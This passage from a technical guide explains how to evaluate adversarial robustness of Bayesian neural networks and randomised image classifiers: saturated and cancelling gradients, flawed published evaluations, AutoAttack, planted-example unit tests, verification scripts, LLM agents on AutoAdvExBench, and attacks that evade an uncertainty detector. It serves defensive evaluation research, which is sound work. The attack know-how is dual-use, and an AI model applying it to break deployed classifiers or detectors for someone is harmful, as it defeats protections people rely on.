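When the outputs are saturated, the gradient of the average loss comes only from samples that the attacker has already fooled. The loss of the mean prediction is the right objective in principle, but its gradient is zero in this case. An evaluator who switches to it without fixing the saturation may therefore see no improvement.

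The simplest remedy is to divide the logits by a constant during the attack. Dividing by 100 turns a margin of 110 into 1.1, and both gradient entries then have size 0.25. This doesn't change the label a single network predicts, but it can change the label a BNN predicts. If three samples have margins of 50, 50 and −300, two of them are almost certain of the correct class, and the mean prediction gives that class a probability of 0.67. After division by 100, the mean is 0.43 and the label is wrong. The evaluator should therefore use the rescaled network only to find the altered images, and score them on the original network.

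Switching to 64-bit arithmetic also helps, but the gradients still vanish at larger margins. The margin at which this happens rises from about 17 to about 37 for the correct logit, and from about 104 to about 745 for the wrong logit.

### Noise and cancellation

If the attack uses too few posterior samples, the sign of the gradient at many pixels is close to random. As a quick test, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing one random choice and attacking the resulting network alone. If the attack still fails, it probably has another fault. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness step by step and see when the attack starts to weaken.

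Cancellation, by contrast, persists however many samples the attack uses. Suppose half of the posterior samples become less confident when a pixel gets brighter, and the other half when it gets darker. The average gradient at that pixel is then close to zero. In 2020, Carbone, Wicker and four co-authors argued that this happens to every pixel in an ideal BNN.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The theorem in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* concerns the gradient of the loss, averaged over the posterior:

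$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ on the data manifold}$$

It assumes unlimited training data and an overparametrised network, meaning one with enough weights to represent any function the proof needs. It also assumes that training has fully converged, so every network in the posterior has zero loss on the manifold. Finally, it assumes that the posterior is exact, that the prior favours no set of weights over another, and that the manifold is smooth almost everywhere.

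The proof has three steps. First, the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so any nonzero gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. Second, every network has a counterpart that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has the opposite perpendicular gradient. Adding a function that is zero on the manifold and has the required slope away from it produces this counterpart. Third, the two networks fit the data equally well and have the same prior weight, so they have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

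The third step requires the networks with a given gradient to have the same total probability as those with the opposite gradient. Having a counterpart for each network is not enough. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, by Bortolussi and the same co-authors, makes this condition explicit. It describes the earlier result as a conjecture about the average and gives a new proof under different assumptions.

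The new proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent normal priors behaves like a Gaussian process. In a regression problem, the average output of such a process is a weighted sum over the training points, $\bar f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$, where the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. If the kernel depends on the dot product, $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$, the slope in a direction $v$ is

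$$\sum_i a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)$$

Now let the manifold be a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin, and let $v$ be perpendicular to it. Then $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training point, so the sum is zero. The proof extends to the kernels of common BNNs and to classification, and it holds for a training set of any size.

If the kernel depends only on the dot product, the protection is real, because the average output stays the same however far the attacker moves in the direction $v$. The kernels of BNNs also depend on the length of $x$, so the proof gives a zero slope only on the manifold itself. Images of digits also don't form a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved manifolds, since distant training points often have little influence on a prediction, but they don't prove it.

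They also tested the theory on a problem with a known manifold, a line in two-dimensional space. With 512 hidden units, the average perpendicular slope was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC-trained BNNs, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. This supports the theory in a setting much simpler than image classification.

### What a zero gradient leaves open

A zero gradient at an image says nothing certain about the points around it. Let $t$ be the distance from the image in some perpendicular direction, and suppose that two posterior samples have the margins

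$$m_1 = 4 + 20t - 1000t^2, \qquad m_2 = 4 - 20t - 1000t^2$$

At $t = 0$ both samples classify the image correctly with a margin of 4, and their slopes of 20 and −20 cancel. At $t = 0.1$ the margins are −4 and −8, so both samples are wrong. FGSM misses this adversarial example because it computes its gradient only at the image, where the gradient is zero. If PGD starts with a random step to $t = 0.02$, the slopes there are −20 and −60, and both point towards the adversarial example.

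The loss gradient can also vanish without averaging. Cross-entropy is never negative, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so even an ordinary network has a zero loss gradient wherever its loss is exactly zero. Yet Bortolussi and colleagues themselves point out that such a network can be vulnerable despite having learned the true function perfectly.

The theorem also doesn't make the individual networks safe, because their gradients may be large even though the average vanishes. An attacker can attack a few fixed networks sampled from the BNN and try the resulting images on the full BNN, as Feng and colleagues recommend when other attacks fail. The theorem doesn't extend to every kind of ensemble either. Carbone and colleagues expect no protection from bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a different random selection of the data, because those networks vary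 along the manifold instead of perpendicular to it.

They acknowledged that real networks never reach the limit and that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how close a network is. They also saw that a very small average gradient could still have a useful sign, which is all FGSM uses. They therefore added a comparison with random noise to their experiments.

### The original test and two ways to read it

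Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs with HMC and variational inference and attacked 500 images from each dataset at a radius of 0.1. They averaged the gradient over 250 posterior samples, and PGD took 15 steps. The random attack moved every pixel up or down by 0.1, with the direction chosen by chance. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Data and training | Clean test accuracy (approximate) | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
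|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 95 | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 89 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 92 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation of the theorem, reasoning that FGSM and PGD failed because the averaged gradient had vanished. Under the standard guidance, the same result is a warning that the attacks may be weak. According to Carlini and colleagues, if random search finds adversarial examples that other attacks miss, those attacks can be improved.

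On both readings, the gradients were useless, and the figures for MNIST with HMC support this because accuracy under attack was no lower than on clean images. The readings differ on whether useless gradients make the network robust, and the table shows that they do not. The network labelled 485 of the 500 images correctly after PGD but only 425 after random noise. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples within the radius for at least 60 images, and the network's robust accuracy was at most 85%.

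The table can't show why the gradients were useless. Carbone and colleagues also plotted the averaged gradient and found that it shrank towards zero as they added samples, while the gradients of single networks stayed much larger. That fits the theorem, but averaging 100 independent noisy values shrinks the noise to a tenth anyway. Rescaling the logits can help to distinguish opposite gradients that cancel at an image from gradients that have rounded to zero, because it should restore only the latter.

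Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 BNNs of different designs and found that the more accurate HMC networks changed their predictions less under FGSM. They saw this as further support, since accurate networks should be closer to the limit. Saturation could produce the same trend, because more accurate networks may also be more confident and so give FGSM smaller gradients. The plots don't allow a direct comparison with ordinary networks, because the attack radius differed between training methods.

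### Five warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to masked gradients. BNN experiments at a radius of 0.1 or less show three of them, although the networks come from two studies:

| Warning sign | Result for BNNs |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | FashionMNIST with variational inference: 83.4% under FGSM, 91.6% under PGD |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | MNIST with HMC: a genetic algorithm beat PGD, as Yuan and colleagues found |
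| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | MNIST with HMC: 85% under random signs, 97% under PGD |
| A larger radius doesn't increase the attack's success | No figures |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | No figures |

Later researchers used the list as a test, taking the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense didn't rely on masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that parametric noise injection did rely on masking, even though its inventors had reported none of the five signs. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how large the noise should be, so the network's predictions vary much as a BNN's do.

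Popovic and colleagues trained such networks on adversarial images from 100 ImageNet classes. At a radius of 4/255, the version with noise in the weights kept 60.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, compared with 50.9% for the same design without noise. When they averaged the gradient over 25 noise draws at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had made the network less robust, but ordinary PGD failed to reveal this. All five variants of the defense that they tried at this radius fell below the noise-free network when the gradient was averaged.

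Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist but warn that it still won't catch every case. They averaged gradients. Attacking the loss of the mean prediction is usually stronger, which makes it a stricter test.

### The re-evaluation and its missing radius

Feng and colleagues found that the BNNs in this evaluation had very large logits, which gave zero gradients for a large share of the samples. The code also averaged gradients and applied the softmax twice. They corrected the loss, removed the second softmax and divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. They then scored the altered images on the original network, without rescaling. These are the accuracies on MNIST in per cent:

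| Training and evaluation | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, as published | – | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| HMC, re-evaluated | 95.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference, as published | – | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Variational inference, re-evaluated | 97.4 | 51.5 | 0.07 |

The drop from 97.0% to 2.2% doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone. PGD took 40 steps in the re-evaluation and 15 in the original, and the radius probably increased from 0.1 to 0.3. Feng and colleagues' table doesn't give a radius, but they say in their appendix that corrected PGD brings accuracy to nearly 0% at a radius of 0.3, which is also the default in the attack code they reproduce. At that radius, the attacker could change each pixel three times as much as in the original test.

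Their appendix on smaller radii doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only BNNs they trained themselves. They found that these had no marked advantage over ordinary networks at any radius, and that accuracy at small radii varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, so a single pair of networks can't settle the matter.

The re-evaluation shows that these BNNs fail almost completely at the usual MNIST radius, and that a standard gradient attack is enough to break them. Since useful gradients reappeared after the corrections, the networks can't have been close enough to the theorem's limit to be immune to gradient-based attacks. Feng and colleagues changed several things at once, so their figures don't isolate the contribution of saturation. At a radius of 0.1, nobody has published a corrected PGD result for the same networks, and the 85% under random noise remains the best published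 bound for the HMC network. Feng and colleagues dispute only the experiments offered to support the theorem, not the theorem.

### What the later version changed

The latest version of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* dates from February 2024, two months before the re-examination, so it contains no reply. It does replace the original table with results for new networks that have a single hidden layer of 512 units. The radius on MNIST is still 0.1, and the attack averages gradients over 50 posterior samples. A third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, joins FGSM and PGD. The MNIST accuracies in per cent are:

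| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Variational inference | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |

These results look more trustworthy than the old ones because PGD now does more damage than FGSM in every row. The claim is also weaker, since the BNN trained with variational inference keeps 50.8% under PGD, compared with 93.8% for the differently designed one in the 2020 paper. The HMC network still loses only five points, but the new table leaves out the random-noise column, so readers can't repeat the check that exposed the problem in the first version.

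The attack may also have been weak against the ordinary network, which kept 33.4%. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, strong attacks left an undefended MNIST network of a different design with 2.4% at a radius of 0.11. The new table therefore suggests an advantage for HMC at a small radius, but doesn't establish one. An evaluator could test for this advantage by repeating the attack with rescaled logits and the loss of the mean prediction.

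### Attacks that don't need the gradient

If the gradient is useless, an attacker can search without it, as the genetic algorithm of Yuan and colleagues does. Its largest improvement over PGD implies that it cut an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to about 57%, compared with about 95% under PGD. On FashionMNIST, at a radius of 0.05, the algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30%.

Yuan and colleagues also compared five ways of approximating the posterior on MNIST. Networks trained with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training, fell to about 10% accuracy under PGD, far below the HMC networks. They concluded that gradient attacks work better when the approximation is cruder. This could be because a better approximation makes a network more robust or because it masks the gradient better. The genetic algorithm succeeded against HMC, so masking explains at least part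 of the difference. Even so, they note that the HMC networks kept considerably more accuracy than people usually report for ordinary networks.

Attacks that avoid the exact gradient can still fail. ZOO estimates the slope from the difference in loss between nearby points. If the output is saturated, both that difference and the estimated slope are zero. If the BNN draws new samples for each query, the random variation can hide the small difference that ZOO measures. This may explain why ZOO did no better than PGD against HMC networks. It also weakens Bortolussi and colleagues' claim that BNNs resist gradient-free attacks, because that claim rests on ZOO alone. Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common kind on which existing gradient-free attacks fail.

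Two other approaches avoid saturation. A surrogate attack takes its gradients from a copy of the BNN. A hard-label attack uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for instance, starts from an image the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. It takes many more queries than PGD. The evaluator should average enough posterior samples to keep the label stable between queries.

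A gradient-free attack should almost never succeed on an image where a well-run gradient attack fails, so the evaluator should compare the attacks image by image. Any images where the gradient-free attack succeeds but PGD fails are the best place to look for zero or misleading gradients.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the remedies below are starting points.

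| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy | The attack hardly moves the images | Measure the pixel changes and count the images whose gradient is exactly zero |
| The gradient is exactly zero and the loss is 0 | Saturated outputs | Divide the logits by a constant or use 64-bit arithmetic, then score on the original network |
| The loss is infinite or not a number | The correct class's probability has rounded to zero | Average the logarithms of the probabilities with a log-sum-exp function |
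| Two gradients from independent samples disagree in sign at many pixels | Too few posterior samples | Use more samples per step |
| Single networks have large gradients, but the average stays near zero with many samples | Cancellation | Start from random points, or attack a few fixed samples and test the images on the full BNN |
| The attack fails even on one fixed posterior sample | Saturation or an error in the attack | Repair the attack on that network before averaging |
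| FGSM beats PGD | Noisy gradients or a badly chosen step size | Plot the loss at each step, use more samples and try smaller steps |
| Random noise breaks images that PGD misses | Zero or misleading gradients | Inspect the gradients on those images and start PGD from the successful noise |
| A surrogate or gradient-free attack beats PGD | Masked gradients | Count an image as broken if any attack succeeds, then repair PGD |
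| A much larger radius doesn't lower accuracy | The attack gets stuck or the images don't move | Increase the radius until the attack succeeds, then find out why it fails below that point |

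## Strengthen the attack and test that it works

An attack with a correct gradient can still fail because of its hyperparameters, such as the number and size of its steps. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on default settings, because settings tuned on earlier defenses may work badly on a new one.

### The order in which to strengthen an attack

The evaluator should start with the repairs that need the least computation, because the later ones multiply the amount required. An attack with 1,000 steps, ten restarts and ten posterior samples per step computes 100,000 gradients per image. The evaluator can save time by running each stronger attack only on the images on which the previous one failed.

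The first step is to run the attack for more iterations, which shows whether it had converged. Carlini and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, attacks with steps of one brightness level usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though an attack on one defense needed a million. They recommend doubling the number until the success rate stops rising. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

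With a step size of $\alpha$, a pixel needs $2\epsilon/\alpha$ steps to cross its allowed range, or 20 steps if $\alpha$ is a tenth of the radius. Smaller steps may not get far enough, and much larger ones jump between the limits. Starting with large steps and shortening them over time often works best. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

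Third, restarting from random points helps because a search can get stuck in one part of the region and succeed in another. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points have worked well. With a randomized classifier, however, repeated attempts also produce errors by chance. If it mislabels an unaltered image in 2% of its predictions, ten attempts will include at least one error 18% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose one final image and score it with fresh posterior samples.

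The fourth step is to use more random draws per iteration, which reduces the noise in the gradient. It comes after the first three because it adds computation to every iteration of every restart.

The fifth is to try another loss. Cross-entropy gradients can round to zero when the classifier is confident, but the difference between two logits doesn't have this problem. A common choice is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

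$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −0.75, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. For a BNN, the evaluator should use the logarithm of the mean prediction in place of logits. The ratio needs at least three classes, so for a two-class problem such as cats and dogs the evaluator should use the plain difference.

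Aiming the attack at each wrong class in turn also helps. An attack that raises the probability of a particular wrong class can succeed where one that lowers the probability of the correct class fails, and vice versa.

The sixth step is to attack a simplified copy of the model and transfer the resulting images to the full model. TransferPGD+, for example, attacks the network with dropout switched off before it attacks the full model. The evaluator can also simplify the copy by replacing an unusual averaging rule with a plain mean. The attack on the copy should continue until the copy assigns high confidence to the wrong label, because such images transfer better.

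A standard suite of attacks comes last. It isn't designed for the model under test, but it can catch something the evaluator overlooked. If it beats the tailored attack on some images, the tailored attack can still be improved.

### What AutoAttack does and why it can overstate robustness

AutoAttack is the usual suite. It runs four attacks in sequence and passes on only the images that are still correctly classified:

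| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss |
| APGD-T | The same search with the DLR loss, aimed at one wrong class at a time |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class |
| Square | Makes random changes to square patches and uses no gradients |

Its main advantage is that it leaves little to tune, so researchers can compare results across papers. It also protects against the failure of a single attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that kept 32.3% accuracy under its original PGD attack and 8.2% under automatic PGD, but only 0.7% under FAB.

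The standard version of AutoAttack is designed for models that always give the same output for the same input. APGD shortens its steps based on how the loss changes, and in a random classifier the loss also changes by chance. AutoAttack's `rand` variant, which is meant for random models, runs two versions of APGD and averages gradients over repeated draws. For a BNN, `rand` is the weaker average-loss attack unless the evaluator wraps the model so that it returns the logarithm of the mean prediction.

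Randomness also affects how many attacks count as successful. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the classifier has mislabelled it, even if the error happened by chance. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested a randomised network on CIFAR-10 with the `rand` variant. Accuracy was 44.5% after the last attack, but they reported an adversarial accuracy of 64.1%, which they describe as the accuracy when the attacked images go back through the network. Many images had probably fooled the network only once, which would explain the gap. A longer attack might have made those errors consistent.

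### The curve of accuracy against radius

An attack must succeed if the radius is large enough. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, so its accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. At a radius of 1, the attacker can replace any image with one from another class, so accuracy must fall to zero. A plot of accuracy against radius should therefore continue until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off or rises before then, the attack is faulty.

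Published papers have failed this test. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense with a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at a radius of 0.5. The defense's paper also reported higher accuracy under one attack (94%) than without any attack (83%). Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and the accuracy fell to 0%. A paper at the same conference a year earlier reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at a radius of 2.5, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

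The curve reveals only severe failures of the attack, because an attack that succeeds on every image at a radius of 0.5 can still miss most adversarial examples at 0.1.

### A unit test with a planted adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test for attacks that works like a unit test in software, which checks one component on a case with a known answer. They alter the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the radius, then run the attack on the altered classifier. If the attack doesn't find one, it is too weak.

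They build a new two-class problem around each test image:

1. Draw random points inside the allowed region around the image, typically 999, and label them and the image itself "inner".
2. Draw one point at a corner of the region, where every pixel has changed by the full radius, and label it "boundary".
3. Pass all the points through the original network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
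4. Train a new last layer on these features to separate the two groups without error. If that is impossible, skip the image.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.

The altered network labels the image "inner" and the corner point "boundary", so the corner point is an adversarial example within the radius. The earlier layers are unchanged, so most features that could make an attack on the original network fail are still there.

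If random guesses find adversarial examples as often as the attack does, the test is too easy to show that the attack works. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare the attack with a random search that gets a similar number of tries. They make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted point, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find.

They applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. The original attacks failed for 11 of the 13. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two:

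| Defense | Original test score | Fault in the evaluation | Published robust accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 4% | Batch normalisation not frozen, too few steps | 60.15% | At most 1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 26% and 63% | Attack ignored the detector | 99% | Below 12% |

The second defense has two scores because a detector needs two tests. In the regular test, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the inverted test the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

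The two evaluations that passed also had problems. In the one for an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision, the attack worked, but the evaluation code gave it the predicted labels instead of the true ones, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the network's mistake. The unit test can't detect this, because its altered network always starts with the right label. For the other defense, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

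Failing the test doesn't prove that a defense is weak, and passing it doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Four of the later attacks also failed the test, even though they had greatly reduced the defenses' accuracy.

To test a defense that uses an ensemble of last layers, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an ensemble of new ones. A BNN needs a similar adjustment. The evaluator could train the new layer on features from many posterior samples, then use fresh samples to confirm that the mean prediction assigns the image and the planted point to different classes.

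### The same attack in different libraries

Evaluators rarely write their own attacks, so they also depend on the quality of the library. AttackBench runs different implementations on the same models with the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks found for each image:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

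Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against radius, and $A^*$ is the area under the curve that combines the best results. The radius $\epsilon_0$ is where that combined curve reaches zero. For example, let $\rho$ be 0.9, $\epsilon_0$ 0.1 and $A^*$ 0.03. An attack with an area of 0.045 scores $(0.09 - 0.045)/(0.09 - 0.03)$, or 75%. A score of 100% means the attack always matched the best known result, and 0% means it found no adversarial examples up to $\epsilon_0$.

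Cinà and colleagues then averaged the scores over five CIFAR-10 models and, separately, four ImageNet models. Some implementations of the same attack got very different results:

| Attack and data | Better implementation | Worse implementation | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, $\ell_1$, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART) | 1 random start against 5 |
| APGD, $\ell_\infty$, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) | DLR loss against cross-entropy |

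In the first result, the extra starts in ART, a widely used attack library, used up the budget before the search could try smaller radii. A fixed budget makes sense for comparing attacks, but a robustness test should let the attacker keep going. Restarts can then only help, so the advice to use them still holds. In the second result, the original code did worse than a reimplementation, so using the original doesn't guarantee the best attack.

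A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), advises users to audit attack code before relying on it. No attack scored 100%, which supports running several. The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks and includes no BNNs, so its ranking is only a guide to which attack to try first on a BNN.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A recent dispute over Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, shows how much a tailored attack can add to AutoAttack. The defense is a randomised ensemble. Its randomness comes from changes to the input and it has no distribution over weights, so it isn't a Bayesian model.

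The network receives each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. Each copy gets random noise, a small shift and slight changes of contrast and colour. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each make a prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the predictions from different layers because they had noticed that after an attack on the final layer, classifiers on earlier layers often still recognise the original object.

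They worried that an attacker could fool one predictor so strongly that it would dominate an average. Their aggregation rule, CrossMax, borrows an idea from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest price. It works in three steps:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's values, subtract the highest value that any predictor now gives that class.
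3. For each class, take the median over the predictors or, when combining layers of one network, the third-highest value.

In this invented example, an attacker has fooled the third predictor:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Second predictor | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Third predictor | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Mean of the logits | 3 | 1.7 | 7 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −1 | −3 |

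The mean gives "car", while CrossMax gives "dog". CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. The score of −3 for "car" depends only on the second predictor, so its gradient gives no information about how to fool the first. As the image changes, a different predictor can supply the median, which can change the gradient abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect and described it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker.

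Under the `rand` variant of AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, they reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable to the top three models on a public leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best. They did not adversarially train these models. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes resembling the target class, and took this as a sign of real robustness.

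*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, re-evaluated the defense. The unit test had a pass rate of 60%, a clear warning because Zimmermann and colleagues require 95%. The tested model had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but this fell to 10.9% as Zhang and colleagues added adaptive steps to the attack.

The design made such steps necessary. Because the input contains random noise, the attack has to average over many draws. Attacking a copy with a simpler aggregation rule avoids the abrupt gradients of CrossMax. A suite with fixed settings does only part of the averaging and doesn't attack a simpler copy.

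### The attackers' own error

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, from November 2024, reported accuracies near zero, but its attack had exceeded the allowed perturbation radius. Fort discovered the error while trying to reproduce the attack, and the attackers promptly acknowledged it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the error.

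The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change allowed grew with each round. In Fort's replication, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds could bring it to 160/255, or 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than enough to turn every image grey. The attackers' correction says the changes were ten times too large, while Fort gives 20 times as the maximum.

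The corrected attack, which respects the radius, produced the 10.9% on CIFAR-10. Fort maintains that the defense keeps some robustness. He cites a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense than the one the attackers tested. That figure is an upper bound from Fort's own attack, and even if it held, it would be far below the 48% first reported.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. This raises a fair question about whether the radius is too large, but the evidence is two images shown with a short list of possible answers, which can't account for a fall of 51 percentage points.

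A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists only if the image is within the radius. Attackers can easily miss such an error, because a broken defense is the result they expect. The attack should therefore save its images, and a separate script should check them without using any of the attack's code. The corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* has such a script. A minimal version looks like this:

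```python
orig, labels = load_test_set()       # from the dataset, not from the attack
adv = np.load("adversarial.npy")
assert adv.shape == orig.shape
assert adv.min() >= 0 and adv.max() <= 1
assert np.abs(adv - orig).max() <= eps + 1e-6
accuracy = (predict(adv) == labels).mean()   # fresh posterior samples
```

The script should load the original images from the dataset, since copies saved by the attack could contain the same error. Because the script compares predictions with the true labels, it also catches the mistake with predicted labels that the unit test missed. Publishing the adversarial images lets critics and defenders repeat the check.

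### Automated attacks on published defenses

Language-model agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 51 published defense implementations and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defense, an agent had to return 1,000 altered images, and the attack succeeded if accuracy fell to less than half its value on clean images. The best agent on the published implementations, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of them and 13 of the simplified ones. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke more of the simplified ones (18) but fewer of the published ones (6).

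These results date from March 2025, and later models are much better programmers, so the success rates are out of date. The benchmark also recorded where the agents got stuck. This is how many of the 51 published implementations the best agent got through at each stage:

| Stage | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier correctly | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

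Most failures happened before the agents began any real search for adversarial examples. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. In another case, an agent replaced a component that had no gradient with one it made up, which returned the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless. When a defense had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

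Some agents also failed on randomised defenses because they didn't recognise that their solution was correct. They compared its output with that of the original code, and the two differed by chance. An evaluator who rewrites a BNN for an attack should therefore fix the random seed or compare averages over many posterior samples when checking the new code against the original.

The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so an agent is a useful extra attacker. A script can also check the images it returns. If the agent fails, the evaluator should find out which stage it reached before counting the failure as evidence of robustness.

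## Test the uncertainty estimate as well as the label

When a system can reject inputs or pass them to a person, a wrong label does harm only if the system accepts it. An attack designed only to change labels doesn't test such a system. Its success rate includes images the system would have rejected. The attack can also leave the uncertainty high, which makes a weak detector look good.

### A detector that caught 96% of simple attacks

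Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors, including the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. It adds up the variances of the class probabilities $p_l$ over $L$ dropout passes (30 in this test):

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \|p_l\|^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l\Big\|^2$$

If all the passes agree, $U$ is zero. The detector flags an image when $U$ exceeds 0.02. With two classes, this means each probability has a standard deviation above 0.1.

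On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the adversarial images made with FGSM and JSMA, an attack that tries to change few pixels, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner then used their own attack, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that produces a chosen wrong label. The detection rate fell to 75% on MNIST and was 95% on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

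Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the detector itself failed. They merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever $U$ exceeds the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a problem of scale. Their attack uses a single constant to balance the loss against the size of the change, but $U$ depends on probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant worked well. An evaluator who stopped at the 60% result might have reported it as partial robustness.

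The second attack left $U$ out of the loss. Carlini and Wagner fixed the random choices of dropout to get $K$ ordinary networks, and added up a loss over all of them:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

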